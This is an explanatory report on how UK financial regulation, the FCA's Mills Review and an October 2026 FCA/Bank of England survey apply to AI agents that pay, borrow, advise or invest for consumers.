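# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's November 2026 approach to AI agents in financial services

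## How UK law decides who needs the FCA's permission

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses UK financial firms and supervises their conduct. On 24 November 2026 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a web page setting out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA used the page to warn technology companies that they may need its authorisation if they offer an AI agent that pays, borrows, advises or invests for people, whatever the companies call themselves. The warning is based on existing law, much of it from 2000 and 2001.

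An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as making a payment, rather than only answering questions. "Agentic AI" is the general name for such systems. If someone asks a chatbot where to keep spare savings, it replies with text and the person decides what to do. An agent with access to the person's accounts could move the money. Reuters, in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), gave a similar example of an agent that shifts idle cash into accounts with a higher yield. A personal AI agent acts for an individual consumer across apps, shops and accounts.

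The Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail finance published in July 2026, put the turning point in the same place. According to the review, AI matters more to financial services "when it moves from supporting action to taking action" (quoted by the law firm Freshfields, 2026). Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, likewise wrote that an agent crosses the line when it stops giving information and starts acting. This is a fair rough guide but not the legal test. Some kinds of financial advice need authorisation even if the adviser never touches the customer's money, so a chatbot that only talks may still need it.

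### The general prohibition

Section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, known as the general prohibition, bars anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK, or purporting to, unless they are authorised or exempt. Authorisation, often called a licence, is permission to carry on regulated financial business. Banks and insurers get it from the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, with the FCA's consent.

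The prohibition applies to a "person". In UK law that word covers companies, and it does not cover software. An AI agent therefore never needs authorisation itself; the business behind it might. To find out, a lawyer would work through five questions:

1. Is the activity on the statutory list, and does it relate to a listed kind of investment?
2. Does the company carry it on "by way of business"?
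3. Does it do so in the United Kingdom?
4. Does an exclusion take the activity off the list in these circumstances?
5. Is the company an exempt person?

Three yeses followed by two noes mean that the company needs authorisation.

The list is in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001*, which the Treasury made under the Act. It has one set of activities and one set of investments, and a regulated activity normally combines an item from each. Advising is a listed activity and shares are a listed investment, so the Order covers a business that advises customers to buy particular shares, but not one that advises them on which car to buy, because cars are not a listed investment. Section 22 of the Act, which sets up this pairing, also extends to a few activities that involve no investment, such as some concerning information about a person's financial standing.

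How the law treats the agent that moves idle cash can depend on details the customer may hardly notice. If the agent buys units in an investment fund, both the activity and the investment are on the list. If it only transfers money between two bank accounts, the transfer is not on the list and falls under a separate regime for payments.

The regulatory perimeter is the boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that do not. The FCA publishes its interpretation of that boundary in the Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG), but a court can disagree with that interpretation.

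### By way of business, in the United Kingdom

Casual help does not require the FCA's permission. Gough Square Chambers (2022), a set of barristers with a consumer credit practice, gave the example of an individual who introduces a friend to a new low-cost lender. A company meets the business condition much more easily, though no single fact is likely to settle the matter. The FCA treats it as a question of judgement in *PERG 2.3 The business element*. The factors include continuity, scale, whether there is a commercial element, and how large the activity is compared with the same person's unregulated activities.

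The Treasury can adjust this condition under section 419 of the Act, and has done so differently for different activities. The ordinary phrase applies to consumer credit. The test for activities relating to securities is narrower, because the regulated activities must amount to a business in their own right. The FCA's guidance, last updated on 16 September 2026, gives the same narrower test for cryptoasset activities. For insurance distribution, the test is whether the person does it for remuneration. A technology company whose agent very occasionally handles shares therefore has more room to argue that it doesn't meet the condition than one whose agent very occasionally introduces people to lenders.

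Giving an agent away free would probably do little to show that a company is not acting by way of business. The FCA's guidance has a worked example about burial societies, religious bodies that provide funeral plans to their members. A society that does this on a not-for-profit basis is unlikely to act by way of business, but the FCA would also consider whether the service benefits wider commercial activities of the provider or an affiliate. The example covers only funeral plans, but on the same reasoning, a company that offered a free agent to draw people to its advertising or subscriptions would struggle to show that no business was involved.

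A supplier might argue instead that it only helps a bank carry on the bank's business. The FCA accepts that argument for employees and for people in roles very close to employment. It considers how tightly the firm controls the person, who bears the financial risk, whether the person deals with customers in their own name, and whether they also work for other clients. It thinks a company is unlikely to succeed with the argument, which would be particularly weak for a supplier that provides the same agent to several banks. A supplier needs the argument only if what it does is on the list. Often it is not, because writing software for a bank that deals with its own customers is not, as such, a listed activity.

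Whether a company needs permission also depends on where the activity takes place. The FCA notes in *PERG 2.4 Link between activities and the United Kingdom* that this is easy to determine in many cases, but harder when the client or part of the service is abroad. This matters for AI agents because many of the companies that build the underlying models are American. A foreign company might hope to rely on the exclusion for overseas persons, meaning businesses that do not operate from a permanent place of business in the UK, which is set out in *Exclusions Applying to Several Specified Kinds of Activity* (2021), a chapter of the Order. The exclusion covers only certain activities, and for several of them it requires a "legitimate approach", meaning that either the customer approached the company unprompted or the company solicited the customer without breaking the restriction on financial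 promotions. A company with a London office could not use the exclusion for business from that office, and one that advertises its agent to UK consumers would first have to comply with the promotion restriction.

### Exclusions, exemptions and the limits of a permission

An exclusion removes an activity from the list in particular circumstances, whoever carries it on. The FCA describes the activities in *PERG 2.7 Activities* and most of the exclusions in the next two chapters. An exemption applies to a particular person. Technology companies are most likely to be interested in the exemption for appointed representatives, which are businesses that carry on certain regulated activities under contract with an authorised firm that accepts responsibility for them. A company could in principle use this exemption to launch an AI agent without its own authorisation, if it found an authorised firm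 willing to accept responsibility for what the agent did.

Authorisation covers only the activities a firm has permission for. Under section 20 of the Act, an authorised firm that goes beyond them breaches a requirement of the regulator. This is not normally a crime, but it is for certain credit activities. An authorised lender would still have to check its permissions before its AI agent began recommending investments.

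### Payments and promotions

Payment services have their own regime, the Payment Services Regulations 2017, with its own list of services and a separate authorisation, which the FCA also grants. Electronic money has a separate regime too. Sprintlaw, an online law firm, points out that each sector regime has its own permissions, capital requirements and conduct rules. The payments list includes starting a payment from a customer's account at another provider and collecting data from such accounts, and customers would obviously want an agent to do both. A company whose agent falls outside the Regulated Activities Order can therefore still need authorisation for payments, and some agents will need authorisation under both regimes.

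Financial promotions are restricted separately from the services a business may provide. Under section 21 of the Act, a business may not communicate an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity unless it is authorised or an authorised firm has approved the content. Treasury orders give "investment activity" a wider meaning than it has in everyday speech. The restriction can apply to a company that carries on no regulated activity. The Treasury lists many exceptions in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Financial Promotion) Order 2005*.

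Some of the wording is hard to apply to AI. To "communicate" includes causing a communication, which makes it hard for a company to disown a message on the ground that a model wrote it. A message from abroad counts if it is capable of having an effect in the UK. Approval applies to the content of a communication, so it is much harder to give for a system that writes new text for every user than for an advertisement, which an authorised firm can read before it goes out. There are also fewer approvers to choose from, because since 7 February 2024 an authorised firm has needed either specific FCA permission or an exemption before it may approve other people's promotions.

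### What a breach costs

Anyone who breaches the general prohibition commits a crime under section 23 of the Act. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. The FCA notes in *PERG 2.2 Introduction* that the fine has no upper limit. Section 25 sets the same maximum prison term for an unlawful financial promotion. Section 24 makes it a separate offence for an unauthorised business to present itself as authorised. If a company commits an offence with an officer's consent or connivance, or through an officer's neglect, section 400 makes the officer guilty too.

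A person who took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence has a defence. This matters because the question is difficult, and Assersohn (2017), writing for commercial lawyers, observed that a person can consider it with legal help and still wrongly conclude that they need no authorisation. A company that had examined each function of its agent before launch and recorded its reasoning would be far better placed to use this defence than one that had relied on calling itself a technology company.

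The civil consequences may worry companies more, because they apply without a prosecution. Under section 26 of the Act, an unauthorised business cannot enforce an agreement it made with a customer in the course of a regulated activity. The customer can recover any money paid, plus compensation for any loss from having parted with it. A customer who backs out of the agreement must return whatever they received under it. For deposits, the depositor can instead ask a court to order the money's return.

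Section 27 extends the same idea to agreements that an authorised firm makes as a result of something an unauthorised third party said or did in the course of a regulated activity. For AI agents, it could be the more important provision. Suppose an unauthorised company runs an agent that finds loans for people, and that this amounts to regulated business. If the agent brings a customer to an authorised lender, which grants a loan, the lender may be unable to enforce that loan even though it has broken no rule on authorisation itself.

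For regulated credit agreements, there is a condition that the lender knew, before making the agreement, that the third party had some involvement. The lender need not have known that the third party lacked authorisation. A lender that recognises an application as coming from a particular company's agent would seem to meet this condition, so lenders have their own reasons to ask whether the companies behind such agents are authorised.

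A court can still allow the agreement to stand, or the money to stay where it is, if that is just and equitable. For credit agreements, the FCA makes that decision, and the firm can take it to a tribunal. If the firm that made the agreement was unauthorised, the court or the FCA must consider whether the firm reasonably believed it was acting lawfully. If an unauthorised third party brought in the business, they must consider whether the authorised firm knew of the breach. *Money Lending Business*, a barristers' note from 33 Bedford Row, refers to *Helden v Strathmore*, a 2010 case in which a High Court judge found that a mortgage lender had breached section 19. That breach brought its loans within these provisions.

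The FCA can also ask a court for an injunction or an order that the business repay its customers. The FCA has said it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

### Why the label makes no difference

Section 22 defines a regulated activity by what is done, what it relates to, and whether it is carried on by way of business. Its text as of August 2026 does not mention artificial intelligence or software, and it has no category of "technology provider" or "bank". A company that arranges a share purchase for a customer is therefore carrying on the same activity whether a person, a web form or a language model handles the steps. If a company could avoid authorisation by describing itself differently, it could easily evade the prohibition, and customers would lose protection for reasons they could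 not see.

Because software changes often, a company has to check again whether it needs permission whenever a new version of its agent can do something new. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that bring it within the perimeter. The categories are also old, and it is not always obvious how they apply. According to Albu, the FCA acknowledged that the questions can be complex where a language model relies on personalised context. For example, a sentence about savings accounts may be general information for one reader but look much more like advice for another if the model has been given that reader's income and debts.

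The FCA cannot change which activities need its permission. Parliament set the framework in the Act and left the Treasury to specify the regulated activities by order. According to *Orders under section 22 of FSMA 2000*, both Houses must approve any order that would turn an unregulated activity into a regulated one, normally in advance. The FCA publishes guidance, decides applications and enforces the law.

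Bringing cryptoassets into the system took three years and required action from all three bodies. In 2023 Parliament added them to the definition of "investment" in sections 21 and 22. Regulations in 2026 modified the promotion restriction for certain purposes from 25 February, and in September the FCA updated its perimeter guidance to cover the new cryptoasset activities. Ministers would have to go through much the same process if they decided that some function of AI agents deserved its own entry on the list.

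### The rules that come with authorisation

Once a firm is authorised, it must follow the FCA's own rules, which the FCA can change. Latham & Watkins explain in *The AI Revolution* (2026) that these rules are mostly not specific to any technology and apply however a firm runs its business. Two sets of them come up often in discussions of AI.

The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. Because the duty is about results, a firm cannot meet it just by showing that it sent the right documents.

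The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) makes named senior managers personally accountable for their area of a financial firm. If a bank's AI agent harms customers, the regulator can ask what the responsible manager did to prevent it, whether the bank built the agent or bought it. The firm itself must certify the fitness of other staff whose roles could cause significant harm.

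## From no separate AI rules to the Mills Review, 2024 to October 2026

The FCA cites the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR to explain why it has not written separate rules for AI. It took this position in its AI Update of April 2024, repeated it in 2025 and kept it through 2026. Over the same period, banks began testing agents, MPs criticised the regulators, and an FCA director reported that parts of the framework would come under strain.

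### Why the FCA did not want AI rules

The FCA gave its reasons on 27 January 2026 in an engagement paper, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*. It thinks that its existing rules, which set principles and outcomes, already mitigate many of the risks. It also observed that many problems people associate with AI, such as discrimination, exclusion and poor transparency, existed before AI, although AI changes their scale and speed. For example, an insurer that sells poor-value policies has a problem under the Consumer Duty whether an actuary or a model set the price.

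The FCA preferred to help firms test their systems, and it opened an AI Lab in 2024. The Lab's Supercharged Sandbox, which Nvidia supports, gives firms data and computing power to build and test products. The Lab also runs AI Live Testing, a service that lets firms test their use of AI with the regulator.

This approach drew more criticism as banks moved towards AI agents. In December 2025 Reuters reported that British banks were racing to deploy them, creating new risks for the regulator. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who in a firm is accountable when AI causes harm.

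Later that month, the FCA announced a long-term review of AI under Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The announcement, *Mills Review to consider how AI will reshape retail financial services*, repeated that the FCA did not plan AI-specific regulation. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) noted that the review followed MPs' criticism of regulators. By June, the FCA had also promised a publication on good and poor practice, which was closer to what the MPs had asked for.

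### What the FCA asked Mills to do

The FCA's Board asked Mills to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The engagement paper invited views on how the technology might develop, how it would affect firms and markets, how consumers would use it, and how regulators might need to change. Wholesale markets and effects on employment were outside the scope unless they were relevant to retail finance.

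The paper also limited what Mills was likely to propose. It said it was premature to recommend major changes to regulation or law, and described the task as working out how the FCA should apply its existing frameworks. But the FCA did raise questions about the regulatory perimeter, asking whether AI systems could provide services equivalent to advice or intermediation while staying outside regulation, and how much business might move to them. It compared this to mobile wallets, whose providers capture value from payments without becoming traditional regulated firms.

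Mills received 140 written submissions by the 24 February deadline or soon after. According to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), the web page accompanying the report, his team also used a consumer survey, focus groups and a comparison of how other countries regulate AI. He published the report on 6 July 2026.

Mills judged the FCA's approach as an insider. He had helped to build the Consumer Duty and wrote that he was proud of it. Respondents also knew from the engagement paper that the FCA did not want new prescriptive rules. His finding that the framework is broadly sound, and that respondents agreed, therefore deserves a little less weight than it would from an independent body, and his criticisms of the framework probably deserve more.

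### From supporting action to taking it

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) mainly argues that AI becomes more significant for finance once it takes actions itself. In most current uses, a person still decides what happens next. A model might summarise a customer's file or draft a reply, and an employee has a chance to notice if the draft is wrong. An agent connected to the firm's systems could update the file, send the reply or start a payment before anyone checks.

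Mills described the change as a spectrum of five roles for the human. His examples for a consumer run roughly as follows:

1. **Operator.** The person uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise the terms of an account.
2. **Collaborator.** The person and the AI work together, perhaps comparing savings products and refining the search.
3. **Consultant.** The AI leads and the person guides it. It might build a plan for switching accounts and ask about preferences.
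4. **Approver.** The AI prepares an application or a transfer, and the person signs off the key steps.
5. **Observer.** The AI acts within limits agreed in advance and keeps a log, which the person can review.

At the first level, the main worry is whether the summary is accurate. At the fifth, a customer may have agreed months earlier to let an agent move savings whenever it found a better rate. If it then moves money the customer needed for rent, the customer consented in some sense, but not to that transfer. The bank, the company behind the agent and the developer of the model might all have contributed to the problem, and the customer would have to work out whom to complain to.

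Mills did not predict that all of finance would reach the fifth level, and thought full autonomy was unlikely to suit either the current framework or public attitudes in the UK. He expected firms to automate routine, easily reversed tasks and to keep stronger controls on actions that are high in value or matter a lot to the customer. But he thought the technology could move along the spectrum quickly. He cited measurements by the evaluator METR of the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. That length, measured by how long the tasks take a human, grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Because these are coding tasks, and a 50% success rate is far too low for moving customers' money, the figures are better evidence of the pace of improvement than of whether an agent is ready to run a household's finances.

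He then went through the main regulatory regimes and judged at which level each would come under strain.

| Regime | Works effectively | Becomes more complex | Comes under pressure, or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Levels 1–3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Consumer Duty | Levels 1–3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Levels 4–5 |
| Regulatory perimeter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3–5 |
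| Operational resilience | None | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |

These judgements are not based on measurements, but they suggest that the two regimes the FCA relies on most remain workable the longest. The perimeter starts getting harder to apply at the second level, when AI only compares and ranks options, because the ranking can already affect what people choose. Operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep important services running through a disruption, is under some strain from the start because many firms depend on the same few AI and cloud providers.

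Elsewhere Mills wrote that existing regulatory levers continue to work effectively through the first three levels. This claim is more reassuring than his assessment of each regime, and it fits the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime much better than the other three regimes.

### How many people want an agent to manage their money

When the report came out, the FCA highlighted the finding that a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million UK adults, were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within pre-set goals. The figure comes from an online survey that Yonder Consulting carried out between 21 and 29 April 2026. Yonder questioned 5,026 people with a day-to-day bank account, which about 98% of UK adults have, and set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability.

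The sample is large, so chance would not change the result much. However, Yonder described services that might plausibly exist soon and asked people how likely they would be to use them. Respondents did not have to hand over any money or data, and people often say they would use a product that they never take up. Mills's summary also slightly overstates the finding when it describes one in five adults as open to AI making decisions for them, since the survey asked about AI that keeps to goals set beforehand.

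In the same survey, only 13% of consumers said they would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, compared with 36% of those who already used AI for personal finance. An agent that managed someone's money would usually need such access, so a fair number of those who liked the idea may not have thought about what it requires.

Actual use was mostly more modest. Of the people who did at least one personal finance activity, such as budgeting or paying bills, 16% already used AI to help, mainly asking it to explain, summarise or compare. Use was higher for difficult subjects: 20% of those reviewing investments and 17% of those managing debt used AI, against 7% of those dealing with bills and subscriptions. People were therefore more likely to consult AI on matters where a mistake could cost them most than on low-stakes chores.

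Among AI users, 75% trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. About a quarter of all consumers agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Around two thirds worried about having no protection if something went wrong, yet Mills found that many people did not realise how little recourse they might have when they relied on a general-purpose tool. These findings are compatible, because someone can worry about protection in general and still assume, when using a particular app, that an ombudsman would help.

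### The seven recommendations

Mills addressed his recommendations to the FCA's Board and executives, who were free to reject them. He recommended that the FCA should consider whether to:

1. **Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter**, starting with a review of general-purpose AI tools that fall outside it.
2. **Strengthen system-wide coordination and oversight.** This would include closer work with the Bank of England and with the data protection, competition and communications regulators, and a joint plan for incidents in which one AI failure affects many firms.
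3. **Monitor the transition to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks.** The FCA would explain how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply as people step back from individual decisions.
4. **Scale up the AI Lab** so that the FCA could assess models itself and rely less on what firms and developers say about them. Mills did not want the Lab to certify models.
5. **Enable the foundations for agentic finance.** An agent would need a way to prove its identity and to show what the customer has allowed it to do, including the limits and how to revoke the permission.
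6. **Build an AI-enabled supervisory model**, in which the FCA's own agents would watch for problems across firms and markets.
7. **Develop a free, public-interest AI service** to give people reliable financial information and guidance, perhaps with the Money and Pensions Service, a public body, in a central role.

For the fifth, Mills preferred to build standards for agents into Open Finance, the plan to extend customer-controlled data sharing from payment accounts to savings, pensions, investments and insurance. He acknowledged that Open Finance may develop more slowly than AI. If it does, agents would be handling savings and insurance before the common standards existed.

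The sixth recommendation indicates how far Mills himself trusted agents. He proposed that the FCA's agents prepare information requests and flag unusual firms, but that human supervisors approve what happens next. He ruled out the observer level for the regulator. Firms would presumably cite this if the FCA criticised them for keeping too many people in the loop.

### What Mills proposed for the perimeter

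The perimeter recommendation matters most to technology companies. Mills accepted the perimeter's basic design, and noted that the FCA can regulate a listed activity whether the business doing it is a bank, a technology firm or a dentist. He was less sure that the list still covered the activities that influence people's money.

Mills thought that companies behind general-purpose chatbots might have influence comparable to that of authorised firms without equivalent duties. For example, someone might tell a chatbot about their income, debts and pension, ask what to do, and buy one of two products it shortlists. An authorised firm that gave the same help would have to follow rules on advice, promotions and customer outcomes. Mills had not seen technology firms trying to enter finance as a core business, but he noted that referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing could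 give them a financial interest in what their tools recommend.

He therefore proposed a review of the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose language models outside the perimeter. It would look at how people use these models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and whether authorised firms are at an unfair disadvantage. Lawyers would examine how the advice boundary works in a conversation, how the "by way of business" test applies to a general-purpose tool, and how the rules on promotions and arranging apply when a single conversation runs from a first question to a purchase. The FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend that the government move the perimeter, or change nothing.

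The legal part of this review could be the most important. Mills's glossary defines "advice-like support" as highly personalised support from AI models that falls outside the perimeter but would count as regulated advice if it fell within it. The definition assumes that this support is outside the perimeter, which is what the lawyers would be examining. The law has no exception for chatbots, so some of this support may already be regulated business that nobody has challenged. If so, the FCA could deal with part of the problem by explaining and enforcing the present law. Otherwise it would need help from ministers, which would take much longer.

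Mills recommended only that the FCA consider reviewing the perimeter within three to six months. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) overstated this to clients, saying that the FCA will carry out the review in that time. Mills was also inconsistent about whether the review should take place or finish within that period, which matters because six months from publication would be early January 2027.

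For the longer term, he suggested that the FCA ask for more power, in three areas:

- **Critical third parties.** The Treasury can designate technology suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it, and the regulators then oversee the services they provide. Mills wanted the FCA to consider asking for wider powers, because the regime covers only systemic problems.
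- **Designated activities.** The Treasury can bring a particular activity under regulation without requiring the businesses that do it to become fully authorised. Mills suggested that the FCA seek direct powers here.
- **Digital markets and consumer law.** The Competition and Markets Authority has powers over large technology companies and unfair commercial practices under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Mills suggested giving direct powers under the Act to the FCA and other sectoral regulators as well.

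The designated activities regime looks like the best fit for a company that has a chatbot influencing financial choices but is not otherwise a financial business. Under it, the FCA could, for example, require such companies to disclose paid placement without subjecting them to all the rules that apply to a bank or an investment adviser. That example is not in the report, and Mills did not say which activities he would designate.

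### How the FCA responded

Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, welcomed the report on the day it came out. Alder told the press that its recommendations built on work the FCA was already doing and that the existing approach had helped the regulator keep pace, which gave little reason to expect a change of direction.

The FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), in October 2026. It gives examples of good practice and of areas for improvement, taken from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and the AI Lab's testing programmes. Such examples can help a firm judge what the FCA is likely to accept, but they add no new legal duties. That month Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, also gave a speech on AI at a Bloomberg policy event, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*.

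The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had made the fuller argument to a technology industry audience on 24 June, two weeks before Mills reported. "Legislation will never keep up," he said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). He said some areas would still need detailed rules, but traditional rule-making would no longer work in others. The FCA would do more to guide firms through technological change, and would sometimes act before legislation caught up. He gave the example of buy now, pay later credit, which took about six years to come within the regulatory perimeter, though the FCA intervened sooner.

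Rathi also expected the FCA to make regular use of its competition and other system-wide powers, which it had previously treated as exceptional. This is quite an assertive programme, and it shifts the FCA's effort from writing rules to using powers it already has.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In *FCA speaks on regulation in the age of AI*, FIN judged that Rathi's speech did not change the FCA's previous stance. In *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, an opinion piece in City AM, Salem (2026) treated the Mills Review as a significant move away from a hands-off approach to agents that make financial decisions. FIN is right about the rules, since the FCA was still not proposing a separate set for AI. But Salem has a point about the FCA's attention to the issue, because an official FCA review had now identified general-purpose chatbots as a possible gap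 in regulation and suggested powers to close it.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Most of the people Mills consulted thought that the existing rules were adequate, or at least that new ones would not help. Respondents broadly supported the outcomes-based approach and mainly wanted the FCA to explain how it applied. No firm argued for changing the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime. Sanders (2026), in *'An essential guiding light for firms'*, likewise found that industry experts broadly welcomed the recommendations, although some warned that regulators and firms needed to stay aligned. Firms obviously benefit from avoiding new obligations, but they also have to comply with unclear ones, so their preference for clarification over new rules deserves some weight.

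The best argument for the FCA's position is that detailed AI rules would quickly go out of date. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models (the most capable of their time) between starting work in late 2025 and publishing in July. A rule requiring a person to approve every action might be sensible for one generation of agents but pointless for the next, especially if the person ended up clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day. A duty to avoid foreseeable harm does not have this problem, because it covers more harms as agents improve and firms learn how they fail.

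Personal accountability has a similar advantage. A firm racing to deploy AI might decide that growth was worth a fine, but its managers are less likely to think so if the regulator can hold them personally responsible.

The critics' case starts with the difficulty of proving compliance. A senior manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. If the firm's agent runs on a model that another company supplies and can update, the manager is answerable for behaviour they may not be able to inspect. Many firms told Mills that they had limited visibility into such models or control over them. The manager is still legally accountable, but neither the manager nor the regulator can easily say which steps would have been reasonable. In *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), Slaughter and May asked what happens when the human in the loop disappears.

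Better guidance could deal with much of this. The FCA could say what testing it expects before launch, what a firm should monitor afterwards, and when someone has to be able to stop the agent. Lawyers were already giving firms similar practical advice. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, suggested that firms map their "autonomy footprint", meaning where their systems act and how independently. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) told firms deploying agents that they would need to think carefully about authorisation, outsourcing and accountability. So the FCA probably has the stronger argument on authorised firms for now, provided that its guidance keeps up.

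The argument is much weaker for risks that no single firm controls. If several lenders use the same model and an update makes it reject more applications from one group of customers, each lender may see only a slight change, even though the group may find credit much harder to get everywhere. Personal agents could create a similar risk in savings. About £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, partly because people don't bother to move it. Agents that moved it continually would help those savers, but banks rely on stable deposits, and many agents using similar models might move money at the same time.

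Rules that each firm follows separately cannot do much about this, which is why Kirk and colleagues take the report to mean that supervision could not remain firm-by-firm. The danger was already real in cyber security. The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had prompted the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury to hold urgent discussions with the largest financial firms, according to Slaughter and May.

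Companies outside the perimeter are the other weak point. The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime do not bind companies that are not authorised, however flexible the FCA hopes they are. General consumer law may help these companies' customers in some cases, but Mills cited the Law Commission's finding that its effectiveness can depend on the context and that it may need reform. Consumer advisers and advocacy groups told him that people were already making poor financial decisions because of inaccurate or incomplete AI answers. He did not give the number of cases or the amount of money lost, so this is evidence that the harm exists but not that it is common.

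Rathi's point about slow legislation is a good reason to prefer flexible rules inside the perimeter, where the FCA can reinterpret them as agents change. But outside the perimeter the FCA has far fewer rules to reinterpret, and only ministers and Parliament can add an activity to the list of regulated activities. If adding one took as long as it did for buy now, pay later, a process that began with the Mills Review would finish in 2032.

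## How far financial firms had adopted agents by October 2026

On 26 October 2026 the FCA and the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey of firms they regulate. Most firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but hardly any had given them broad autonomy, and few expected to let them make payments or trades within the following year.

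### Who answered, and what the percentages refer to

This was the fourth survey in a series that began in 2019. It was voluntary, though the law firm Burges Salmon encouraged all firms to respond.

Banks, insurers and investment firms were among the 196 firms that responded, but only 105 firms completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), the fullest press account of the results, reported that 86% of responding firms used AI and that 80% had deployed agents. The 86% is a share of all 196 firms (about 169 firms), but the 80% is a share of only the 105 that completed the full survey (84 firms).

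These results do not show how many of the other 91 firms had agents. If none did, which is an extreme assumption, the share among all 196 respondents would be 43%. The true share was probably below 80%, because firms with a lot of AI to describe probably had more reason to finish the long version.

Other figures are shares of AI systems rather than of firms. They depend heavily on a few large users, so they can describe the typical firm poorly. Almost half of firms reported ten or fewer systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of the total, according to Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

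### What firms let their agents do

Of the full-survey firms, 80% had agents and another 14% planned to introduce them within 12 months, leaving about six firms with neither agents nor such plans. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The numbers of firms are approximate and assume that all 105 answered the question.

| What the agents do | Share of full-survey firms | Number of firms |
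|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The headline figure of 80% uses a broad definition of an agent that includes decision-support agents. Such an agent might take several steps, such as searching a customer's file, comparing options and drafting a recommendation, but an employee takes the action that affects the customer. The best estimate for agents that carry out actions themselves is 46%, or somewhat more if some firms reported conditional autonomy without also reporting rule-bound agents.

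Conditional autonomy looks most like Mills's approver level and broad autonomy like his observer level, where he expected the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime to come under pressure. At most two firms had clearly reached the observer level, so firms' own agents had not yet put much of that pressure on the two regimes. This gives some support to the FCA's decision to keep them as they are for now. It is much less reassuring about the regulatory perimeter, which Mills expected to come under strain much earlier.

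Firms most commonly used agents for coding and general office productivity. A smaller share, 16% of the full-survey firms, used them for automated communications with customers. Including firms that planned to do so within a year, the figure was 34%.

Firms were far more cautious about using agents for sensitive activities, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes (deciding whether to grant a loan, for example). No more than 9% used agents for these activities or expected to within the year. That is about nine firms, including those that only had plans, so the number already using agents for any one of them was presumably smaller. The 9% limit seems to apply to each activity separately, so the share of firms in at least one category could be higher if different firms chose different activities.

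Most firms whose agents could act were therefore using them for other things, such as writing code or handling internal paperwork. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026), in the trade publication FOW, similarly reported that autonomous trading remained limited. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that drew on the Financial Times. These firms are among the most technically capable in finance and have used conventional trading algorithms for years, so they are unlikely to be holding back because they could not build such a system.

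An international comparison also suggests that 80% is a high estimate of serious use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed the industry worldwide for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). According to Burges Salmon's summary, over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. The UK may well be ahead of the world average, but a firm that gives its programmers a coding agent can truthfully report that it has deployed agents, even if it hasn't changed how it treats customers.

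### Dependence on outside suppliers

Firms buy a growing share of their AI from outside suppliers, which provided 17% of reported systems in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. The share rose faster among systems that firms rated as highly material (roughly, those that matter most to the business or its customers), from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026.

The share of AI systems that were highly material fell from 16% in 2024 to about 7% in 2026, even though their number rose. The total must therefore have more than doubled, as firms added many less important systems. Many of these were probably in operations and IT, which grew from around 22% of all systems to 31%. No other business area had more than 11%.

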